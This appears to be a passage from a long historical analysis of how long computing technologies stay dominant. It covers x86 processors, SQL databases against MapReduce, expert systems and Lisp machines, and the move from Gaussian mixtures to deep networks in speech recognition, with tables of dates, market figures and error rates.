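| Field | Measure | x86 dominant from | Displaced | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCs | Number sold | mid-1980s | unfinished | about 40 years so far |
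| Servers | Number sold | about 2000 | unfinished | about 26 years so far |
| Servers | Revenue | mid-2000s | unfinished | about 20 years so far |
| Servers with accelerators | Revenue | about 2010 | early 2026 | about 15 years |
| PCs, servers, phones and tablets together | Number sold | mid-1980s | about 2011 | about 25 years |

The last row covers all general-purpose computing devices, where x86 lost its lead when smartphones began to outsell PCs. If the field also includes the processors in cars, routers and household appliances, x86 may never have been dominant. By 2017 manufacturers were making about 20 billion RISC processors a year, and x86 accounted for around 1% of all 32-bit and 64-bit processors.

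Every period of dominance in the table lasted more than ten years, but the choice of field still matters for forecasts made partway through one. By 2005, x86 had led for about twenty years. A forecast that it would lead for another ten would have been right for PCs but wrong for computing devices as a whole.

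## SQL databases and MapReduce

Business programs depend on a database much as PC programs depend on an instruction set. The database stores an organisation's records, and each program contains requests for them written in the database's language, which has usually been SQL since the late 1980s. In the 2000s, MapReduce, Google's method for processing very large files on clusters of cheap computers, became a rival to SQL. Many companies adopted it, but it led for only about seven years.

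### The relational model

The databases of the 1960s linked records in fixed structures. A customer's record might point to that customer's first order, which pointed to the second, and programs had to follow these pointers. IBM's *The relational database* describes specialists writing entire programs to fetch a single item, on mainframes that cost hundreds of dollars a minute to run. Rearranging the records could break the programs.

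Edgar Codd of IBM proposed an alternative in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (1970). He wanted programs to keep working when the data grew or the machine stored it differently, a property he called data independence. In his model all data sits in tables, and only shared values connect the rows of one table to those of another. For example, a shop might keep a table of customers and a table of orders, with a customer number in both. In SQL, which IBM developed in the 1970s from Codd's idea, a request for the customers in Oslo who have ordered a lamp looks like this:

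```
SELECT DISTINCT name
FROM customers JOIN orders ON customers.id = orders.customer_id
WHERE city = 'Oslo' AND product = 'lamp'
```

The query describes the result and leaves the method to the system. Suppose there are 100,000 customers, 200 of them in Oslo, and five million orders. The system could read all five million orders and look up the customer for each, or it could find the 200 Oslo customers first and use an index, which works like the index of a book, to fetch only their orders. At 50 orders per customer, the second plan reads 10,000 orders. The system's optimiser estimates how much work each plan would take and picks one. If an administrator later adds an index or spreads the tables over 50 machines, the same query runs faster.

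In the 1970s, supporters of the older pointer-based databases and of Codd's relational model argued over whether programmers should state what data they wanted or write the steps for getting it. The relational side won, although the first optimisers were slow. By the late 1980s, companies were selling SQL systems that ran one query across many machines without users needing to know that more than one was involved.

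### How MapReduce works

In 2003, Google had to process more than 20 terabytes of web pages to build its search index, using large numbers of ordinary PCs, some of which were always breaking down. Its programmers kept rewriting the same complicated code to divide the work and recover from failures. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) described a library that did this for them. Programmers wrote only a map function, which turned each piece of input into key-value pairs, and a reduce function, which combined all the values that shared a key.

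The main example in "MapReduce: Simplified Data Processing on Large Clusters" counts how often each word appears in a set of documents. If the documents were "the dog saw the cat" and "the cat slept", the program would count "the" three times, "cat" twice, and every other word once.

1. The library splits the input into pieces, normally of 16 to 64 megabytes, and a master program assigns each piece to a machine. Here each machine gets one document.
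2. The map function emits the pair (word, 1) for every word. The first machine produces (the, 1), (dog, 1), (saw, 1), (the, 1) and (cat, 1), and the second produces (the, 1), (cat, 1) and (slept, 1).
3. Each machine divides its pairs among the reduce tasks by applying a fixed formula to the word. With two reduce tasks, "cat" and "dog" might go to the first and the other words to the second. Since every machine uses the same formula, all the pairs for a word go to the same task.
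4. The machines running the reduce tasks fetch their pairs over the network and sort them by word. This step is called the shuffle. The second task now has "saw" with the value 1, "slept" with 1, and "the" with 1, 1 and 1.
5. The reduce function adds up the values for each word. The totals are cat 2, dog 1, saw 1, slept 1 and the 3.

The programmer can also have each machine add up its own pairs before the shuffle, so that the first machine sends (the, 2) once. With real documents this greatly reduces network traffic.

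Because the tasks do not depend on one another, the master can recover from a failure by rerunning the lost tasks on other machines. Dean and Ghemawat tested this by sorting a terabyte of data on about 1,700 machines, which took 891 seconds. When they killed 200 of the 1,746 worker processes partway through, the job took only 5% longer. The master also started duplicates of the last few tasks in case a faulty machine was delaying the job. Without the duplicates, the sort took 44% longer.

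MapReduce spread quickly inside Google. One phase of the indexing program shrank from about 3,800 lines of code to 700 when rewritten with MapReduce. Google's clusters ran about a thousand MapReduce jobs a day in 2004, and a 2008 version of *MapReduce* reports 100,000 jobs a day, processing more than 20 petabytes. Outside Google, programmers used Hadoop, an open-source version that Yahoo began developing in 2005. Cloudera, Hortonworks and MapR sold software and services for it.

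### The quarrel with database researchers

Database researchers were unimpressed by MapReduce. In January 2008, David DeWitt and Michael Stonebraker, who had both built influential database systems, published *MapReduce: A major step backwards*. They objected that MapReduce returned to an outdated style of programming, searched by brute force because it had no indexes, used techniques more than 20 years old, lacked most features of a modern database and did not work with existing database tools.

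The first complaint repeated the argument of the 1970s, since MapReduce programmers again had to write the steps for getting the data. MapReduce also had no schema, a stored description of fields and types that databases use to reject bad records, so one corrupted file could silently break every program that read it. DeWitt and Stonebraker also expected trouble with the shuffle, because a job with 1,000 map tasks and 500 reduce tasks creates 500,000 files, and many machines then try to read from the same disks at once. But they admired MapReduce's recovery from failures, which depended on keeping those files.

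The following year they joined a team that measured the difference. *A Comparison of Approaches to Large-Scale Data Analysis*, by Pavlo, Paulson and colleagues, compared Hadoop with two SQL systems on five tasks, using a cluster of 100 machines. The SQL systems were Vertica, from a company Stonebraker had co-founded, and a commercial product the paper called DBMS-X. Averaged over the tasks, DBMS-X was 3.2 times as fast as Hadoop, and Vertica was 2.3 times as fast as DBMS-X.

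The gap was widest in a task that combined one week of a log of website visits with a table of page rankings. Hadoop read 155 million visit records to find the 134,000 it needed, and took about 24 minutes. Both SQL systems had stored the log in date order and finished within a minute and a half.

But Hadoop was much easier to install, and it loaded data up to three times as fast as Vertica and almost 20 times as fast as DBMS-X. The SQL systems also struggled to count the links in a collection of web pages, a task that needed custom code. A bug in DBMS-X prevented the team from running the code as intended, and Vertica did not support such code.

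Dean and Ghemawat replied in 2010 in *MapReduce: A Flexible Data Processing Tool*, arguing that the benchmark had measured weaknesses of Hadoop or the test programs that were not inherent to MapReduce. MapReduce could read from an indexed source, and a company that started a new log file each day could process only the files for the week in question. The Hadoop programs had also stored records as plain text, which took 1,731 nanoseconds per record to interpret, compared with 20 for Google's binary format.

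The faster format would not have closed the widest gap by itself. Pavlo and colleagues found that just reading the two tables from disk, without interpreting the data, took about 600 seconds, far longer than either SQL system took for the whole task. Splitting the log by date would have helped much more, because Hadoop could then have skipped most of the reading. Such a split is a simple form of index that the programmer has to set up and remember to use.

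Dean and Ghemawat's strongest point was about loading. On many of the tasks, loading the data into a database took five to 50 times as long as analysing it once with Hadoop. Suppose loading takes 20 times as long and the database then answers each query 3.2 times as fast. The database comes out ahead after *n* queries if

20 + *n*/3.2 < *n*

which means 30 queries or more. If loading takes only five times as long, it needs eight queries, and at 50 times it needs 73. Google's indexing program used most of its intermediate files once or twice and threw them away, so MapReduce suited it. A retailer queries the same sales records for years and is better off with a database.

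### Spark, and Google's departure

Neither side of the dispute foresaw that MapReduce would lose its lead in its own area, processing huge files with custom code, to newer systems of the same kind.

MapReduce's main weakness was work with many steps. Finding the ten most common words, for instance, takes one MapReduce job to count them and usually another to rank the totals. Building Google's search index took a sequence of five to ten jobs, and each job wrote its results to files for the next to read. Spark, which researchers at Berkeley began developing in 2009, lets the programmer write the whole sequence as one program. It plans the steps together and can keep intermediate results in memory.

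Apache Spark's *Spark wins Daytona Gray Sort 100TB Benchmark* reports that in a 2014 sorting competition, a team from Databricks, the company that Spark's creators founded, sorted 100 terabytes in 23 minutes on 206 machines. The previous record was 72 minutes on 2,100 machines running Hadoop MapReduce. The machines were different, but better disks do not explain the result. The Spark cluster's disks had about a fifth of the Hadoop cluster's estimated total throughput, according to the figures in *World record set for 100 TB sort*.

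Still, the result counts against Hadoop more than against the MapReduce method. Spark shared the sorting record with Themis, an efficient implementation of MapReduce from the University of California, San Diego. Sorting is also a single job, so it did not test Spark's advantage on long sequences of steps.

By then Google had largely abandoned MapReduce. Stonebraker and Pavlo, in *What Goes Around Comes Around... And Around* (2024), recount that it moved its web-crawl processing to another system in 2010, within a year of Dean and Ghemawat's reply. Google wanted to update its copy of the web continuously, and MapReduce handled data only in large batches. In June 2014 Urs Hölzle, who ran Google's technical infrastructure, told a conference that "we don't really use MapReduce anymore" and that the company had stopped years earlier. BigDATAwire's *Google Re-Imagines MapReduce, Launches DataFlow*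 (2014) reports his reasons: long sequences of jobs were cumbersome to write and maintain, MapReduce could not process live data, and it tended to break down beyond a few petabytes. Hölzle had a reason to stress these faults, since he was introducing Cloud Dataflow, a product meant to replace MapReduce, but he was also describing a decision Google had already made for its own work.

Investors took longer to give up on Hadoop. Data Center Knowledge reported that the Hadoop company MapR raised $110 million less than a week after Hölzle's speech, in a round led by Google's venture capital arm. Stonebraker and Pavlo write that the Hadoop market collapsed during the 2010s, after many companies had bought clusters and found little use for them. Developers had trouble fitting their work into map and reduce functions, and many wanted SQL. Facebook built Hive, which translated SQL-like queries into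 Hadoop jobs. Cloudera later built Impala, an SQL system that used Hadoop's file storage but not its MapReduce software.

Much of MapReduce survives in the systems that replaced it. Perry (2014) explains in *Sneak peek* that Cloud Dataflow evolved from MapReduce and has corresponding basic operations. One applies the programmer's code to each item separately, as map and reduce did, and another gathers all items with the same key, as the shuffle did. Spark has equivalents of both and has also added SQL. Stonebraker and Pavlo credit MapReduce with influencing how modern SQL systems recover from failures and add machines, and with reviving the practice of storing data separately from the computers that process it.

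### How SQL absorbed its other challengers

SQL faced challengers both before and after MapReduce. Object databases, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, stored data in the form that programs used internally, so programmers did not have to translate it into tables. XML databases, in the late 1990s, similarly let programmers avoid tables by storing data as documents in a text format that labels each piece of data. Stonebraker and Pavlo regard the document databases of the 2000s, such as MongoDB, as a return to the same idea.

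A document database can keep a customer and all of that customer's orders in one nested record, so a program can fetch everything at once to display the customer's account. Nested records are less convenient when the same fact belongs in many places. If 10,000 orders each contain a product's description, correcting it means changing all 10,000 copies, whereas a relational database can store the description once and have each order refer to it.

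The makers of document databases and similar systems, known as NoSQL, also promised speed. They dropped SQL and strict transactions, which guarantee that a group of changes, such as the two halves of a bank transfer, takes effect completely or not at all. But by the end of the 2010s almost all of these systems had added a language resembling SQL, and many had added strict transactions. MongoDB did not add a language resembling SQL until 2021.

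SQL systems meanwhile took over the most useful features of their rivals:

| Challenger | What it offered | How SQL systems responded |
|---|---|---|
| Object databases | Custom data types | Extensible types, from the 1990s |
| Document databases | Nested records in the JSON format | JSON in the SQL standard, 2016 |
| Text search engines | Fast search of documents | Text indexes in all the leading systems |
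| Graph databases | Queries about networks, such as friends of friends | Graph queries in the SQL standard, 2023 |
| Vector databases | Search by similarity of meaning | Vector indexes in many leading systems, 2023 |

Vector databases came with the recent growth of AI. A neural network can turn a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To find passages relevant to a question, the database looks for the embeddings closest to the question's. Several SQL systems added this kind of search within a year of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, although they had taken several years to add JSON. Stonebraker and Pavlo suggest that vector search came faster because demand was unusually strong and the work was fairly small, since a vector index is just another index and most vendors could use an open-source library.

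SQL systems changed internally as much as their features did. Over the past 20 years, every established vendor of databases for analysis has switched from storing data by row to storing it by column, so that a query reads only the columns it needs. Customers kept their SQL queries, which was possible because Codd had separated queries from storage from the start. The Pentium Pro similarly ran existing x86 programs on a new internal design.

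Stonebraker spent his career building relational systems, and he and Pavlo are openly partisan. They predict that specialised vector databases will become unnecessary. They admit some exceptions. Scientists mostly keep large arrays of measurements in their own file formats, text search engines remain separate products, and many data scientists work with tables in Python instead of SQL.

### Database use in 2025 and 2026

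Relational databases still lead in recent surveys. Linuxiac's *Oracle, MySQL, and SQL Server Remain the World’s Most Popular Databases* (2026) reports the January results of DB-Engines, an index that estimates popularity from signs such as web searches and job adverts. The top four of its 429 systems were Oracle, MySQL, SQL Server and PostgreSQL, all relational. PostgreSQL, usually called Postgres, descends from a research project that Stonebraker led in the 1980s. According to Pulse, 55.6% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used it, up from 48.7% a year earlier and about 15 points ahead of MySQL.

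Datadog's *State of Postgres* draws on database connections recorded by the company's monitoring software. The share of organisations running Postgres for live applications rose from 54% in July 2024 to 60% in May 2026. Datadog found that MySQL and MongoDB were growing too, so Postgres has not displaced document databases.

None of these figures measures SQL's share of new databases or of spending. An organisation that runs both Postgres and MongoDB counts towards both, and Datadog's data cover only its own customers. Still, a rival about to overtake SQL would probably appear near the top of at least one list. The companies gaining ground in data analysis are not replacing SQL either. Redgate (2026) singles out Databricks and Snowflake for growth in the DB-Engines ranking, and customers query both companies' systems in SQL.

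### The two spells

The best measure of relational databases' dominance is the share of new applications that use them, but nobody counted this regularly in the 1980s. Relational systems were already the leaders when object databases challenged them late in that decade, so the late 1980s are a reasonable starting date for their dominance. Even if it began in 1995, it has lasted over 30 years.

MapReduce counts as dominant only in a narrower field, the processing of large files with custom programs on clusters of ordinary computers. Inside Google it was dominant by about 2004 and lost its lead between 2010 and 2014, probably early in that period. Elsewhere Hadoop led from about 2008, and Spark probably overtook it for new programs around 2015. These dates are estimates based on how the software spread.

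| Technology | Field | Dominant from | Displaced | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational databases with SQL | Databases for new applications | late 1980s | unfinished | nearly 40 years so far |
| MapReduce | Large-scale custom processing at Google | about 2004 | about 2011 | about 7 years |
| Hadoop MapReduce | The same work elsewhere | about 2008 | about 2015 | about 7 years |

The two MapReduce rows describe one technology in two places, so a count of cases should include it only once. Its spell of dominance was shorter than any completed spell among supercomputers or x86 processors, but whether it belongs in the count depends on how the field is defined. If the field is all analysis of large data sets, SQL systems probably always took more of the spending and MapReduce never dominated. The length of the spell also depends on how broadly the technology is defined. If it is the general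 pattern of mapping, shuffling and reducing, Spark continued it and the spell has not ended. The same difficulty arises with hybrid language models, which keep part of the transformer and replace the rest.

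## Expert systems and Lisp machines

The systems that replaced MapReduce kept most of its basic operations. The expert systems of the 1980s were the first AI method that businesses bought in quantity. They fared worse than MapReduce because the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed at about the same time as many of the companies that sold them failed.

An expert system gives advice on a narrow subject by applying rules that programmers collect from human experts. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, an exhibition text from 1985–86, reported that several hundred were in industrial use.

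### How rules reach a conclusion

Each rule has an "if" part and a "then" part. A separate program, the inference engine, decides which rules to apply. Suppose a customer orders a disk drive for a computer whose only cabinet is full, and the system has three rules:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If the order has a controller but no free slot for it, add an expansion cabinet.
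3. If the order has an expansion cabinet but no cable to connect it, add the cable.

At first only rule 1 fits the facts, so the engine adds a controller. The controller has no cabinet, so rule 2 fits and the engine adds one. The cabinet makes rule 3 fit, and the engine adds the cable. No rule fits after that, so the engine stops.

This method, forward chaining, works from the facts towards a conclusion. Backward chaining starts with a possible conclusion and looks for facts that support it. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that advised doctors on antibiotics, used backward chaining. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) gives one of its rules: if a patient has meningitis that may be bacterial, a stained culture that shows no organisms, and serious burns, then there is some evidence for the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. To test for that bacterium, the program found the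 rules that mentioned it in their "then" part and asked the doctor about the burns and the culture.

Because the rules are separate from the engine, a programmer can add a rule without changing the rest of the program. But the rules still depend on one another through the facts they create. If the manufacturer releases a cabinet with a built-in cable, rule 3 starts adding a useless part to orders, even though nobody has edited it.

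### XCON

The best-known expert system configured orders for Digital Equipment's VAX computers. A typical order had about 90 components, with many restrictions on how they could fit together, and the company had tried and failed to write an ordinary program for the job. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University created a rule-based program in 1978, first called R1 and later XCON, and Digital began using it in 1981.

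By 1986 XCON was processing 80,000 orders a year, according to *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*. A set of slides called *XCON* puts the savings at nearly $25 million a year rather than $40 million. Both are secondhand accounts from long afterwards, so "tens of millions" is about as exact an estimate as they support.

XCON's upkeep is better documented. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital designed a new rule language, RIME, to rewrite it in. Wright (1993) calls upkeep the system's most serious drawback and gives a similar rate of change, 40 to 50% a year. His figure also comes from Judy Bachant, who co-wrote the 1987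 paper, so it is hardly independent.

Digital was nevertheless still using XCON in 1989, when *A Natural History of Expert Systems* described it as one of the most successful systems of its kind.

### Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation

Many expert systems were written in Lisp, a programming language from the 1950s that suits work with symbols. An item in a Lisp list can be a number, a word or another list. Its type is known only when the program runs, so an ordinary computer needs extra instructions to check it. In 1974, researchers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory began designing a workstation that stored a few extra bits with each item to mark its type, so that the hardware could do the checking.

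*Symbolics, Inc* (Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues) compares an early Lisp machine with the PDP-10, a large computer that researchers shared. A short program for calculating factorials took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on the Lisp machine. The PDP-10's Lisp could refer to only about 262,000 memory locations, too few for a large expert system.

In 1980 people from the laboratory founded two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). Texas Instruments and Xerox later entered the market. Phillips puts 1986 sales of Lisp machines at $200 million and Symbolics' share at 58%, or $116 million, which is close to the $114 million of revenue in the company's accounts.

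The leading software companies were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group. They sold shells, which are inference engines without rules, and customers supplied the knowledge. Inference had sold licences for its shell, ART, to about 300 firms by 1989, according to INPUT's *Addendum on Market Perception of Inference Corp* (1989).

Japan's government unintentionally helped the boom along. Its Fifth Generation project, which KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter* dates to 1982, aimed to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge and to make AI a reality by 1992. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, and Pamela McCorduck published a book warning that Japan might overtake America in AI. Feigenbaum had co-founded both Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, so he stood to gain if readers acted on the warning. Britain responded with its own programme, Alvey, and the Pentagon's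 research agency, DARPA, launched a Strategic Computing programme. The Japanese project ended in 1992 with research prototypes but no commercial products. Phillips reports that later writers blamed excessive expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of research institute in Japan, and researchers' lack of enthusiasm.

### The collapse from 1987

LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Graylin and colleagues give Symbolics' revenue for the years around the fall:

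| Fiscal year | Products | Training, consulting and other services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Product sales fell by 45% in two years. Horton (1988) reposted an IEEE news article reporting that the company lost over $25 million in fiscal 1987. Xerox closed its Lisp business in 1989, Texas Instruments dropped its machine in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

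Companies selling expert system shells were also losing money. Tech Monitor reported that Teknowledge lost $6.7 million in one quarter on sales of $3.8 million and was cutting 60 of its 200 staff. *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), an extract from a report by the consultancy Ovum, said that all four leading American software companies in the field had run into losses and cut back.

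Customers, however, went on buying. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimated what American vendors earned from tools for building expert systems:

| Type of tool | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Small tools for PCs and Macs | $11 million | $6.5 million |
| Mid-sized tools for PCs and workstations | $22.5 million | $23.5 million |
| Mainframe tools | $11 million | $22 million |
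| Lisp-based tools | $20 million | $22.5 million |
| Tools for one type of problem | $3 million | $6 million |
| Total | $67.5 million | $80.5 million |

These numbers are rough. The newsletter served people who built and managed expert systems, its editor collected sales figures from vendors under a promise of anonymity, and some vendors would not cooperate that year. Ovum's estimates were about twice as high. Still, the editor had no obvious reason to invent the shift from small tools to mainframes, and the newsletter reported that many vendors were doing badly. It also announced that "the AI winter is over", meaning the period when money and interest drain out of the field. That was too hopeful. Aion and AI Corp, the two companies it had rated best placed, agreed to merge in 1992.

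### Rules, workstations and forecasts

The cost of rules is the explanation most closely tied to the method itself. Senator (2026) argues in *Implications for AI Research* that shells were a poor business because customers still had to collect and write down the knowledge, which was the main expense. The finished systems were also unreliable near the limits of what their rules covered, and they could not learn. Even a good system might save little. Diagnosis, for example, is only a small part of a doctor's job.

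All of this was also true in 1983, yet the market grew. High upkeep better explains why expert systems stayed a specialist product than why the market crashed in 1987.

Competition from cheaper workstations fits that date better. In 1985 ART ran only on Lisp machines, but a year later it also ran on general-purpose workstations from Sun and Digital. By 1988 a Symbolics machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun that could run Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000. The Sun could also run other software. Symbolics' founder claimed that programmers were ten times as productive on his machines, but they first had to learn a new set of commands, and most companies had few people who knew Lisp. Software firms then began rewriting their tools in C, a more common language, which Tech Monitor called a "body blow" to makers of Lisp hardware. Cray faced the same pressure from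 cheap microprocessors a few years later.

This explanation fits the hardware makers well. If companies had stopped wanting expert systems, sales of tools for ordinary computers should have fallen along with sales of Lisp machines, and by Cutter's estimates they did not. It fits the software companies less well, because they could move to the cheaper machines and often did. Their problem was partly price. Johnson and colleagues found that large firms would not pay $50,000 a copy for a tool that served a single user.

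Phillips puts expert-system sales at $74 million in 1985, and a 1986 projection put them at $800 million by 1990. Cutter's figure of $80.5 million for 1989 covers only American tool income, so the comparison is loose, but sales seem to have fallen far short of the forecast. Flat sales could ruin companies that had hired for a market ten times as large. Symbolics had grown to more than 1,000 employees and in 1986 signed ten-year leases on offices it soon could not fill.

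Military money made the forecasts look more plausible than they were. Many Lisp machine buyers were researchers in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme, and Graylin and colleagues write that its officials did not demand cost-effective results. When that money ran out, the machines had to compete on price with Sun's workstations. The three explanations therefore account for different parts of what happened. Rules were expensive enough to keep the market small, the forecasts led companies to expand far beyond it, and cheaper workstations took away the hardware business.

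### What survived

Rules moved into ordinary business software. Oracle and other database systems added rule processing, much as SQL systems had adopted the best features of their other challengers. Neuron Data, formerly a vendor of expert system shells, turned to business rules, which let a company write policies, such as who qualifies for a discount, separately from the rest of a program. A development tool descended from Aion's also adopted them. NASA's CLIPS, a rule language from the mid-1980s, drew on ART.

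The kind of work XCON did also survived. Trilogy, which former Stanford students founded in 1990, sold software that helped sales staff put together valid product configurations. It wrote its programs in C++ from the start and supplied much of the knowledge itself, so customers did not have to begin with an empty shell. Computerworld's *AI burnout* (1994) described AI features spreading through everyday applications.

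Lisp machine software remained usable even after other computers replaced the hardware. By 1999 it could run in emulation on a Digital Alpha workstation at about the speed of the original chips.

### When expert systems lost their lead

No single rival clearly displaced expert systems and took over their customers. Case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution, was the main topic at the leading American AI conference in 1990. Statistical learning was only starting to leave the laboratory. Neural networks interested researchers, but Cutter found very few commercial uses for them in 1989.

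The best available record is Senator's count of paper titles at a conference that, from 1989 to 1996, accepted only papers on AI systems already in use. The last column is an upper limit on the share of titles with either word, because it was calculated as if no title contained both.

| Year | Papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title | Either word, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 | 40% |
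| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 | 45% |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 | 57% |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 | 42% |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 | 69% |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 | 31% |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 | 24% |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 | 28% |

Counting by title misses many expert systems. In 1983, only six of the 19 papers in the main AI conference's expert-systems category had "expert" in the title. The true share was therefore probably above half into the early 1990s. The drop after 1993 looks real, but some of it may be a change of name. Vendors had begun to avoid the words "expert system" and "AI" because customers distrusted them.

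The crash of 1987 is a poor end date for expert systems, because companies were still putting new ones into service. Ovum contacted 29 banks in spring 1988 and found working systems in 19. Of the 12 systems it studied more closely, at least seven had gone into use in the previous year.

| Technology | Measure | Dominant from | Displaced | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | New AI applications in practical use | about 1982 | about 1994 (1990 to late 1990s) | about 12 years (8 to 16) |
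| Lisp machines | Spending on computers for developing AI software | about 1984 | about 1988 | about 4 years |

The start date for expert systems is based on when XCON entered service and how many expert-system papers appeared at AI conferences soon afterwards. Their dominance could have ended as early as 1990, if research trends reflect what companies were building, or as late as the end of the 1990s, because Senator's counts do not show when any one rival overtook them. Expert systems may therefore have been replaced within ten years or lasted longer. The Lisp machine was almost certainly displaced within ten years, but it may never have been dominant if the measure includes the ordinary computers on which companies ran finished expert systems, as Digital did with XCON.

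## Speech and image recognition

By the time companies were buying expert systems, some speech researchers had already given up on writing down expert knowledge. In 1971 a study group chaired by Allen Newell recommended that speech recognisers combine six levels of knowledge, from sound waves up to meaning. Carnegie Mellon University followed this plan in a program called Hearsay, which had a separate module for each kind of expertise. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* contrasts it with Dragon, a program from the same university that used a single statistical model. Linguists and AI experts doubted that such a simple model could represent language, but such models led speech recognition for more than twenty years. In image recognition, the methods that deep networks displaced around 2012 had probably led for only about eight years.

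### Hidden Markov models

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into short overlapping pieces called frames, one every 10 milliseconds, and describes each by a few dozen numbers that measure the strength of different frequencies. But people speak at different speeds, so the same word may last 30 frames or 60. Early recognisers compared the recording with stored templates.

A hidden Markov model treats a word as a series of states, roughly one for each sound. At every frame the speaker either stays in the current state or moves to the next. The states are hidden because the program observes only the frames. "Markov" means that the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. The standard systems used a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves, to score how well a frame fits a state. Several curves can cover the different ways people pronounce the same sound.

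Suppose the word "see" has two states, "s" and "ee", and a recording has four frames with these scores:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to "s" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fit to "ee" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The speaker starts in "s", stays there or moves on with equal probability at each step, and then remains in "ee". There are three ways to divide the frames:

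- s, ee, ee, ee: 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.057
- s, s, ee, ee: 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.113
- s, s, s, ee: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.008

The total, 0.178, measures how well the recording fits "see". A slower speaker would produce more frames, and the same model would fit them by staying longer in each state.

"Sea" and "see" sound the same, so they get the same acoustic score. To choose between them, the recogniser multiplies that score by the probability of the words themselves, which a language model estimates from counts of word sequences in text. "Sea" is much more probable than "see" after "the".

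The mathematics of hidden Markov models dates from the late 1960s, but only Carnegie Mellon and IBM applied it to speech in the 1970s. Rabiner, in *First-Hand*, recalls that the early version could not yet use Gaussian mixtures and worked rather poorly. He and his colleagues at Bell Labs learned the method after a series of lectures in 1980, extended it, and published a tutorial in 1989. By his account, it was the preferred technology by the early 1990s. Juang and Rabiner reported that several such systems recognised 96% of words correctly with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar. Rabiner was describing his own success, but *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* also identifies hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures as the typical leading system until 2010.

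### Deep networks replace the Gaussian mixture

Researchers had already tried replacing Gaussian mixtures with neural networks around 1990. The computers and training methods of the time could handle only networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output. The gain was too small to displace Gaussian mixtures, which many laboratories were still refining.

Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, explain how deep networks could improve on Gaussian mixtures. A Gaussian mixture assumes that a single one of its Gaussians produced each frame, so each Gaussian learns from a small part of the data. The mixture also gains little from using several frames together. A network can take eleven frames as input and use different units for different things happening in them.

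The usual test is the word error rate, which adds up the wrong, missing and extra words and divides by the number of words spoken. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, used Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. Their network cut the error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%, a relative reduction of a third. Hinton and colleagues give the steps in between:

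| System | Training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 hours | 27.4% |
| One hidden layer, reading one frame | 309 hours | 29.4% |
| One hidden layer, reading eleven frames | 309 hours | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers | 309 hours | 19.6% |
| Seven hidden layers, after further adjustments | 309 hours | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, adapted to each speaker | 2,000 hours | 18.6% |

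Adding layers produced the largest improvement. The seven-layer network had no more weights than the single-layer network that read eleven frames, so its size does not explain the improvement. Gaussian mixtures needed more than six times as much training speech, and several passes over each recording, to do as well as the seven-layer network.

Other tasks showed smaller gains:

| Task | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Relative reduction |
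|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

Hinton and colleagues came from the groups that had built the networks, at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, so they had reason to present the networks favorably. But most of the systems the networks beat were their own companies' highly tuned ones. On the Google task, the older system had also trained on far more speech.

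The networks replaced only the Gaussian mixture. For each frame, the network estimated how likely each of several thousand states was, and a hidden Markov model still joined the states into words. The network's outputs were probabilities of a state given the audio, but the hidden Markov model needed the probability of the audio given the state, so engineers divided each output by how common the state was. Suppose silence makes up 20% of all frames and a rare sound 0.01%. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02, the adjusted scores are 2 and 200, so the rare sound fits the frame much better.

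The networks were trained with the help of the system they replaced. A recogniser with Gaussian mixtures first matched each frame to a state, and these matches were used as training examples for the networks. The rest of the software, including pronunciation dictionaries and language models, needed little change. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* describes the ability to draw directly on decades of earlier work as the main advantage of this combination, usually called a hybrid system.

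### Replacing the hidden Markov model

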